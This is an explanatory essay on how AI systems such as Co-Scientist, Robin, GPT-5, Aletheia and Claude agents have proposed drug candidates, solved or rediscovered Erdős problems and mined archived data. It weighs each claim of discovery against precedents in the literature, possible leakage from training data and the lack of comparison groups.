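Google's Co-Scientist is a group of programs, built on the language model Gemini 2.0, that together produce hypotheses. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. Some of the programs search the literature and write hypotheses, others criticize them, and another runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and ranks them with a rating system like the one used for chess players. The system then revises the winners and enters them again.

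In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five for testing. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukemia cells in a dish.

These three drugs already had some laboratory evidence behind them, and binimetinib had also been tested in patients. In a phase II trial, it had limited benefit for people with relapsed leukemia. In cell cultures, it inhibited three of the four leukemia cell lines at concentrations as low as two nanomolar, which is extremely potent, so strong results in cells don't guarantee much benefit in patients. Co-Scientist had proposed giving it earlier in the disease, which might work better, but an experiment on cell lines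 can't settle that. Cerivastatin's manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 because it sometimes caused fatal muscle damage.

In a second round, Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three from the ranked list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration that halved each cell line's viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

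| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. KIRA6 did so convincingly in one of four leukemia cell lines. In two others, inhibiting the leukemia cells took roughly five and ten times as much drug as inhibiting the control cells. Other researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukemia. Co-Scientist's assessment mentioned this work and rated the idea moderately novel.

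The team also tested seven drug combinations in two of the cell lines. In one line the drugs mostly reinforced each other, and in the other they sometimes worked against each other.

The liver study is smaller but more informative, because it compared the AI's suggestions with a scientist's. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic regulators (proteins that control which genes are active) might drive liver scarring. It suggested three, and Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the work, chose two others after reading the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, but drugs against Peltz's two did not.

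Five targets are too few to show which side chose better. If two of the five were always going to work, random assignment would have given the AI both of them three times in ten. One of the AI's two successful targets was the protein BRD4, and in 2015 Ding and colleagues had published a paper titled *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*. Co-Scientist seems to have chosen well from the published literature, which is valuable, but at least part of its answer could already be found by searching.

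### The bacterial gene-transfer case

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. Phages, viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that injects it into a cell. Some DNA elements found inside bacteria, called cf-PICIs, can produce their own heads but not tails. A tail usually attaches only to certain bacteria, yet researchers kept finding the same cf-PICIs in different species. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London wanted to know how they got there.

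Their experiments showed that the elements attach their heads to tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail gives them access to different bacteria. They had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Before publishing the result, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements use the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range.

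The answer was not in any published paper, so the system can't have copied it from one. But Co-Scientist had a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, whose title contains about half of the answer. The remaining step was to suppose that the elements could use tails from phages that infect other species. The researchers had been slow to consider this because they assumed that the elements could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not make that assumption. The researchers later discovered that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

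The 2023 paper, which critics have treated as a reason to dismiss the result, is closer to a reason to count it as a case of undiscovered knowledge. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already in print, in different places, and that the system put them together, which is almost exactly Swanson's definition. The objection does show that the step was short, and that a reader without the team's assumption might have taken it too.

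Comparing two days with a decade is misleading, because the researchers spent much of the decade finding out whether the idea was true, which Co-Scientist didn't do. They also knew that the question had a good answer when they asked it. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, examined the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and report that some besides the correct one led to new work in their laboratories. But the test used only one question. Asking the system the questions behind 50 unpublished findings from different laboratories would give a success rate.

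### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

Robin, from the San Francisco research organization FutureHouse, also analyzes the results of experiments and uses them to propose the next ones. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin searched 151 papers and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It then drew on about 400 more papers to propose 30 candidate treatments.

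The researchers tested the top five. One of them, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose more drugs. The researchers tested ten of those, and the best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved to treat glaucoma. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632 and is known to be safe enough for use in the eye, so it would be a convenient drug to try.

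Robin's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, but a human analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. The cells were also swallowing fluorescent beads, which the laboratory had available, rather than the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had recommended using and that they have to clear in a living eye.

The idea was also close to published work. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in poorly performing eye cells from human donors, and other scientists had suggested drugs of this class for the wet form of macular degeneration. The remaining steps were to connect the first finding with the dry form, and then to replace the laboratory compound with the related approved drug. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse accepted that people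 could debate how obvious the idea was, and said that what mattered was whether it would help patients.

*Nature* published the work in May 2026, along with the Co-Scientist paper. By then the team had repeated the test in cells taken from human eyes and found a second candidate, an experimental compound called KL001 that acts on the cells' daily clock. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues write in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025, updated May 2026) that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. If so, KL001 is a better example of a new idea than ripasudil, but it is further from clinical use because nobody has ever given it to a person.

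A third laboratory case concerns Alzheimer's disease. *Multi Agent Large Language Models for Biomedical Hypothesis Generation* (Xu, Soto and Shahnawaz, 2025) describes Coated-LLM, a system in which one language model proposes drug combinations, others review them and another moderates. Its accuracy in predicting whether combinations would be effective was 0.74, compared with 0.52 for older knowledge-based methods, and it scored 0.82 on a separate set. The new laboratory evidence is limited to one predicted combination, which reduced the clumping of amyloid protein in a test tube. Many drugs that act on amyloid have failed in patients, so this result is a long way from a treatment.

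### Baricitinib for COVID-19

One hypothesis from a computer search of the literature has passed much larger clinical trials than those of fish oil or magnesium. In early February 2020, Richardson and colleagues at the London company BenevolentAI and Imperial College published *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease* in *The Lancet*. They used the company's knowledge graph to look for approved drugs that might stop the new coronavirus from entering lung cells. An enzyme called AAK1 helps some viruses enter cells, and the graph contained 378 compounds that inhibit it. Of these, 47 were approved drugs and six were strong inhibitors. Several of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. Baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, was safer and could reach an effective concentration in the blood at its normal dose. It also calms inflammation, which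 the researchers mentioned as a second reason to try it.

Three large randomized trials compared deaths within 28 days among hospitalized patients:

| Trial | Patients | Died with baricitinib | Died without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

The difference in ACTT-2 could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal, which was to keep patients from getting worse, but the reduction in deaths was large. RECOVERY is the most reliable of the three because it was the largest. Nearly all its patients were also taking steroids, and it found a 13 percent reduction in the death rate, with a plausible range of 1 to 23 percent. When the RECOVERY investigators pooled nine trials with almost 12,000 patients, the reduction was 20 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration approved baricitinib for hospitalized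 adults with COVID-19 in 2022.

The prediction was right and it saved lives, but the reasoning behind it may have been mostly wrong. Hoang and colleagues (2021) found that baricitinib reduced lung inflammation in infected monkeys but did not reduce the amount of virus they shed. Steroids and tocilizumab, two other treatments that restrain the immune system, also reduced deaths in RECOVERY. It seems likely that baricitinib works by restraining the immune system, the second reason the researchers gave, and that their search for AAK1 inhibitors led them to a good drug partly by luck.

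Doctors might soon have tried baricitinib anyway. The same month, doctors in Wuhan began a small randomized trial of ruxolitinib, a drug that blocks the same inflammatory enzymes. They didn't need a knowledge graph to think of it, since everyone treating severe cases could see the inflammation. BenevolentAI's paper probably led to earlier trials of baricitinib, but it is impossible to say how much earlier.

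Baricitinib is also a success chosen in hindsight. Many groups published lists of possible COVID-19 drugs in 2020, and most of those drugs never became treatments for the disease. Hydroxychloroquine stopped the virus in monkey kidney cells, but in the RECOVERY trial 27 percent of patients who received it died, compared with 25 percent of those who did not.

### Every Cure and the search across all diseases

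The American nonprofit Every Cure is attempting a more systematic search. David Fajgenbaum, a doctor who put an immune disorder called Castleman disease into remission with a drug meant for transplant patients, co-founded it in 2022. Its software scores more than 70 million pairs of drugs and diseases, drawn from about 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases, and people then investigate the highest-scoring pairs. In 2024 the US government research agency ARPA-H agreed to provide up to about $48 million for the work.

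By 2025 its best-known result was a striking but single case, a patient with severe Castleman disease who was about to enter hospice care. The software had ranked adalimumab, a common arthritis drug, highly for the condition, and the patient went into a long remission after taking it.

Another Every Cure project promotes an existing trial result. In a trial of 1,583 women with breast cancer, surgeons in Mumbai injected the local anesthetic lidocaine around some of the women's tumors just before removing them. Badwe and colleagues reported in 2023 that 90.1 percent of the women who had the injection were alive five years later, compared with 86.4 percent of the others. Ideas like this may need money and attention more than discovery, because lidocaine is cheap and off patent, so no company has much reason to advertise the result or pay for a second trial.

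A program that scores every pair could eventually provide a count of failures as well as successes, which the famous cases lack. To do so, it would have to publish its ranking in advance and then report on every pair it follows up. Otherwise, with 70 million scores and funds for perhaps a few dozen trials, it will be easy to find some high-ranked pair that worked.

### The missing comparison group

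Three of the five leukemia drugs that the oncologists first chose were active in cells. Whether that is good depends on how many active drugs they would have picked without Co-Scientist's help. If a third of the plausible cancer drugs inhibit leukemia cells at the doses used, anyone choosing five of them would get three or more hits about 21 percent of the time. If only a tenth do, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Gottweis and colleagues don't give this background rate, so the result could be ordinary or excellent.

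Human selection also makes it hard to judge how much credit Co-Scientist deserves. The oncologists used their knowledge of the disease to choose five of the 30 candidates, and nobody tested the other 25. If the rejected drugs would have worked as often as the chosen ones, the oncologists' selection added nothing, but if hardly any would have worked, the oncologists deserve most of the credit.

A proper test would mix four kinds of candidate drug: the system's top choices, an expert's own choices, drugs that the system ranked low, and drugs drawn at random from those that aren't obviously absurd. Laboratory staff wouldn't know which group each drug came from. Researchers would need about 80 drugs from each group to distinguish a 40 percent success rate from a 20 percent one with reasonable confidence. Robin's team tested 15 candidates in its two rounds, and Guan and colleagues compared three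 targets with two others.

Some studies come closer to this. Gysi, do Valle and colleagues (2021), in *Network medicine framework for identifying drug-repurposing opportunities for COVID-19*, combined several computer methods to rank 6,340 drugs, then tested some of the highest-ranked ones in human cells. About 62 percent reduced infection, compared with 0.8 percent in unguided screens. Even allowing for differences between the experiments, this is good evidence that computer ranking can find effective drugs more often than unguided testing, though it doesn't show that the ranking can do better than a virologist.

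An automated laboratory can also remove the need for people to choose the most promising few hypotheses, because it runs the experiments itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, which worked on yeast genetics in the 2000s, as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produce particular enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. The work suited automation, however, because yeast grows overnight and the hypotheses all had the same simple form.

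Most biomedical experiments are much slower, and a single result often leaves room for doubt. Zitnik (2026) judges in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the evidence for systems that go from hypothesis to experiment and back is still often anecdotal. Zitnik contrasts this with mathematics, where checking a proposed solution takes almost no effort.

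## Mathematics: open problems whose answers were already in print

Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms and definitions they already accept, so in a sense the record already implies everything provable, and finding it takes only search and reasoning. In principle, a computer could find every provable theorem by checking all possible proofs in order of length. This is hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 symbols. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also recall a limit that no amount of computing can remove. Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and a computer can list those axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within the system.

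"Implied by the record" therefore covers both a forgotten side remark and a theorem that might take a century to prove. A more useful question is how much work it takes to get from the published papers to the answer.

### The register of Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023, at first for his own use, and put them on a website. On October 31, 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

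"Open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in practice, at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Such searches are hard because the solutions are as scattered as the problems. Mehtaab Sawhney, now at Columbia University, worked on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students. A 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had already solved it.

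In October 2025 Sawhney tried problem 339 on ChatGPT, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution from a screenshot on the first attempt. The problem came from a 100-page paper that contained many other problems and had been cited by about 700 later works. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then had GPT-5 search the internet for solutions to every open problem. It found published solutions to ten, roughly one in 70, and noteworthy partial progress on ten others.

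These answers had gone unnoticed for different reasons. The solution to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. The solution to problem 515 followed from a paper that covered a more general kind of function and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem.

The partial result on problem 750 is closest to what Swanson had in mind. The problem is whether a certain kind of network of points joined by lines can exist in which you can always choose almost half the points in any finite group so that no lines join them. A 1982 paper had proved something slightly different. In its networks, you can take any finite group of points, discard a few, and split the rest into two sets with no lines inside either set. GPT-5 found the paper and added an easy step that an ordinary search engine couldn't have supplied. The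 larger of the two sets must contain at least half of the remaining points, which gives the result Erdős wanted.

Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, exaggerated these results when he first announced them on social media, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil then deleted the post.

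### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that Aletheia's own checking left 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of these as right or wrong:

| Verdict | Answers |
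|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Most of the 50 answers in the middle row used a technical term in a sense Erdős had not intended, or relied on a mistake in how the website or Erdős had written the problem.

Accounts differ on how many of the 13 solutions were new. Feng and colleagues counted nine before they checked the literature thoroughly, which took more time and effort than any other part of the project. The first version of their paper counted five new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, and Jiang and colleagues still give those numbers. Wouter van Doorn, one of the website's most active contributors, then noticed that Aletheia's solution to part of problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted two weeks before the experiment, on the page for a nearly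 identical problem. Feng and colleagues reclassified that solution in February 2026, leaving four new solutions and nine recovered ones.

Aletheia cited published work for five of the nine recovered solutions. It appeared to work out the other four itself, but it may have learned some of them in training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The answer to Problem 1089, for example, is in a remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's reasoning never referred to that paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel.

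GPT-5 gave the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan an elegant proof for a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof online almost three years earlier. When someone started over and asked GPT-5 Pro whether it had any information about the question, it cited Alon's paper. A model can evidently reproduce a published proof without identifying the source, so it makes sense to ask separately whether anyone has done the work before.

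Whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out matters a great deal for measuring how well it can reason, but not much to someone who only wants the answer.

### Problems 333, 397 and 728

Problem 333 concerns sets of whole numbers that become vanishingly rare as the numbers get larger. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether, for every such set A, there is a set B such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B, and the number of members of B up to N becomes negligible compared with √N. To produce every number up to N as a sum of two members, B would need on the order of √N members, because k numbers give only about k²/2 sums. The question is whether B can always be much smaller when it only has to produce the members of a sparse set.

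On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who was working with Liam Price, posted a proof from GPT-5.2 that the answer is no. They believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human had. As Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman. The paper shows that most sparse sets of a suitable size need a B with at least about √N/2 members. The theorem is about finite sets, but a standard method extends it to the infinite sets in the question. Erdős seems not to have connected the theorem with the question when he asked it three years later.

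Problem 397 uses the numbers C(n), which count the ways to choose n things from 2n. For example, C(2) is 6 and C(3) is 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of such numbers to be equal when they have no n in common. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because this holds for every k from 3 upward:

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

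With k = 3, this is C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). Since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), both sides equal 5,544 × C(49).

GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof tool called Aristotle, later found the same family of solutions. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of one from a 2012 test used to pick China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A commenter on an online forum had called the test problem "too easy". A search limited to research journals would not have found the answer.

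Problem 728 concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro by January 4, 2026. Aristotle then checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody could find the result in the literature, but Tao noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, say the argument seems to have been inspired by the number theorist Carl Pomerance's earlier work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

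### How many solutions had precedents

Tao started a community wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The wiki is no longer updated, and its entries run to June 30, 2026. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, counted those entries.

| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted search for earlier literature | 77 |
| Mostly AI work that built on known literature | 37 |
| Mostly AI work, with comparable literature found afterward | 24 |
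| Mostly AI work, with no comparable literature known | 57 |

Another 116 problems involved significant work by both people and AI. The categories overlap and include partial, incorrect and unverified results. The wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried without success, so these numbers don't give a success rate.

In the last two rows, 24 of the 81 problems, or about 30 percent, had solutions that seemed new but turned out to have a precedent. The true share is probably higher, because some of the other 57 may have precedents that no one has found yet.

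Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved" in the first months after October 2025, mainly through improved literature searches. Bloom's list still had 652 open problems in August 2026, only 33 fewer than in October 2025, partly because it had grown by more than 100 problems.

A failed search for precedents does not prove that none exist. Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed AI searches on the website, which Bubeck and colleagues call a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 about every open problem in October, but two months later Aletheia found published solutions to five more that their search had missed, including problem 333. Feng and colleagues describe their count of new solutions as an upper bound. They think it quite likely that mathematicians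 found the remaining ones years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant.

### Bringing in tools from another field

Some later results combined ideas from parts of mathematics that people had not successfully put together before. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's probabilistic approach. Physics World reports that the model Price used took a different route, which led to a correct proof of less than a page. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives this problem as an example of AI making surprising connections between subfields.

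The best-known case is the unit distance problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen carefully. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1. Larger grids contain distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in many more ways, but the number of unit-distance pairs still grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most mathematicians believed him.

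On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers, such as ones with the square root of −7. Nobody had successfully applied these tools to the problem before. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

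As in Swanson's cases, the problem and the tools behind the unit distance result had both been in print for decades. But Swanson only had to notice that two findings fitted together, whereas the model also had to work out a difficult construction. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who reviewed the proof, called it "intimidating". A program that only suggested trying algebraic number theory would have left almost all the work to do.

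AI proofs had gone much further by December 2026. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all checked in Lean. In September, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, by proving that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. According to Jiang and colleagues, about 10,000 AI agents worked on this for 88 hours, and the proof runs to 166 pages. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. None of these proofs needed a new observation, but they took far more work than reading the existing literature.

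### Whether other sciences are similar

The early successes owed a lot to the choice of problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Many Erdős problems also belong to number theory and combinatorics, where language models have done especially well. Other lists are also biased toward neglected questions. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built from conjectures in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, warns that most of these conjectures have probably received little attention.

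Many excellent mathematicians had tried the unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems, so obscurity can't explain those results. AI has also continued to make progress on problems chosen more recently. Epoch AI (2026) picked 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and by October 29 people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. None of the models it tested had a reported training cutoff later than June, so they could not have learned those solutions in training, though an older solution could still turn up.

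Some problems not posed by Erdős also had published answers that were overlooked. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed a question it had taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature.

Because a computer can check proofs, a system can try thousands of arguments and discard the bad ones without taking up an expert's time, an advantage few other sciences share. But the check covers only the statement that someone has written in the computer's language. It doesn't show whether that statement is what Erdős meant or whether the result is new. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom co-wrote, notes that experts may need time to distinguish a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

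The literature searches are probably a better guide to other sciences than the proofs are. Medical papers also contain side remarks, unfamiliar vocabulary and work in languages that few specialists read, so an AI that can find a lost solution to problem 1043 should be able to find lost medical results too. But while finding a correct proof from 1961 settles the question, a doctor who found a forgotten clinical study from that year would still have to decide whether to believe it, because it might have had too few patients or a poor comparison group.

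## Searches of archived data

Stored data can contain a result that nobody has ever known, because the people who collected the data were looking for something else. A forgotten proof is different because at least its author understood it.

A health survey that records 500 facts about each person contains 124,750 pairs of facts, and a paper on salt and blood pressure uses one pair. Similarly, biologists who sequence the DNA in a bucket of seawater to learn which species live there also store the genes of the viruses in it, and may never look at them. Researchers can later search such data with better software, ask a question that nobody had thought of at the time, or pool several collections that were each too small, although they can't recover what the instruments or interviewers never recorded.

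### The first fast radio burst

In 2001 astronomers used the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to search the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own, for pulsars, dead stars that give off regular radio pulses. Several years later Duncan Lorimer of West Virginia University had a student, David Narkevic, search the recordings for single pulses. One recording contained an extremely bright pulse that lasted less than five thousandths of a second. Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues reported it in *A Bright Millisecond Radio Burst of Extragalactic Origin* (2007), and astronomers now call such pulses fast radio bursts.

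The recording also contained evidence of the burst's distance. Free electrons in space delay radio waves by an amount proportional to D/f², where f is the frequency and D measures how many electrons lie along the path. The burst's lowest frequencies arrived about a third of a second after its highest. Our galaxy has far too few electrons in that direction to cause such a delay, so the source was probably well outside it. Lorimer's team could work this out only because pulsar astronomers store about a thousand measurements a second in many frequency channels. If the observatory had kept only one-minute averages to save space, the burst would have been lost.

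The archived data were not enough to establish whether the burst was real. The team watched the same patch of sky for another 90 hours and detected no more bursts. In 2010 other astronomers searched old Parkes recordings and found somewhat similar signals that clearly came from Earth, and in 2015 a team traced these to people opening the observatory's microwave ovens while they were still running. But by then astronomers had detected other bursts that microwave ovens could not explain, and they have since recorded well over a thousand.

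In 2019 astronomers found a second burst in the 2001 recordings, from four months before the famous one. The delay between its high and low frequencies was about three times as long, which put it outside the range of delays that the original search had covered.

### Anthropic's search of DNA databases

Biologists' searches of DNA databases also cover only a fixed range. They use programs that look for relatives of known genes and sort the results by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such programs miss any oddity outside those features. A biologist looking at the sequence might notice it, but there are far too many sequences for people to look at, and the databases double in size about every four years.

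Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use these enzymes in many laboratory methods. In bacteria, the genes for them are often next to genes whose products work with the enzymes. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on the best 20. A biologist would need nearly two years to review all 3,500 candidates at an hour each.

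One of the 20 came from jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Biologists already knew of the reverse transcriptase, but the agent noticed the DNA beside it, which held a partner gene and a long row of repeated units of about 200 letters each. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agent called this DNA "spectacular" because it could see the repeats "by eye". The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

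All of this was in stored data, but finding out whether phages use the repeats required a laboratory experiment. Anthropic's scientists infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria with a phage that carries the system. During the infection, the cells made large amounts of RNA from the array, in separate short pieces. This new observation makes it unlikely that the array is useless leftover DNA.

Nobody knows what the system does. It resembles CRISPR only in layout. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In it, short RNAs copied from an array of repeats guide an enzyme to matching DNA. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that Yoon and colleagues have not even shown that the reverse transcriptase is active. No one has shown that ART edits DNA, either.

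### Who found the repeats first

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the result on September 23. Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published anything. Mestre told CNN that his doctoral work contained "essentially the same finding".

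Mestre had also used Claude heavily and kept drafts of the dissertation in a private account, so he wondered whether his work had ended up in the model's training data. Anthropic denied this, saying that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and concedes that he can't prove a connection. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

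ART was undiscovered until September by Swanson's rule, which counts only what is in print. Mestre's account, if correct, is further evidence that the pattern was there to find, since people working separately found it too, but it weakens the case that an AI found the pattern unaided. This is the leakage problem again, and in this case no outsider can inspect the training data.

The agents' transcripts provide some evidence against leakage. They show Claude examining the DNA directly and picking out the repeats, and Yoon and colleagues traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. A model that can recognize repeats could find them without remembering a dissertation about them. The other 19 candidates might be more informative. If several of them are also new, and nobody had discussed them with Claude, leakage would be a poor explanation for the search's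 success.

People also disagree about how much human help the agents had. Anthropic's scientists wrote the initial prompt and left the agents alone until the reports were finished. Afterward, the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. They knew that reverse transcriptases were a promising family to search, and they knew which of the 20 reports deserved months of laboratory work.

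### Whether finding the pattern is the easy part

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by one biologist, which the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed. The biologist wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

Japanese researchers found the first CRISPR repeats while sequencing a nearby gene, and published them in 1987 without knowing what they were for. In 2005, several groups reported that the stretches of DNA between the repeats matched phage DNA, which suggested a defense against infection. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012, 25 years after the repeats were first published.

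But the step in 2005 was also a search of stored data. Researchers compared the stretches between the repeats with sequences in public databases, and from the matches they inferred roughly what the system was for. Existing data can therefore help with the harder part of the work too, if the databases contain the right sequences. If the units in ART's array matched something recognizable, Anthropic's agents would presumably have a good guess at its function by now.

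The pattern may be easy to find only for someone already looking at the right piece of DNA, and Mestre's team needed specialized knowledge to find that piece. The agents' main contribution was to look closely at thousands of places that no biologist had time to check, which is useful even if each check is routine.

### Measurements scattered through old papers

Many measurements exist only in the tables and graphs of papers, where a search program can't use them. For example, the measurements food engineers need of how foods respond to microwaves are spread over decades of publications. *Can AI help discover new food physics?* (Mulhollem, 2026) describes AgentXtract, a set of AI agents that Xu Zhou and colleagues at Penn State built to read numbers from text, tables, figures and equations and convert them to a standard form. It collected more than 4,000 records in 30 minutes. Zhou estimated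 that the same work would have taken an experienced graduate student or postdoctoral researcher at least six months.

With the numbers in one place, the team noticed a previously unreported relationship between a food's dielectric constant, which measures how much electrical energy it stores, and its loss factor, which measures how much electrical energy it turns into heat. The relationship held across more than 100 foods. No single paper could have shown this, because each covered only a few.

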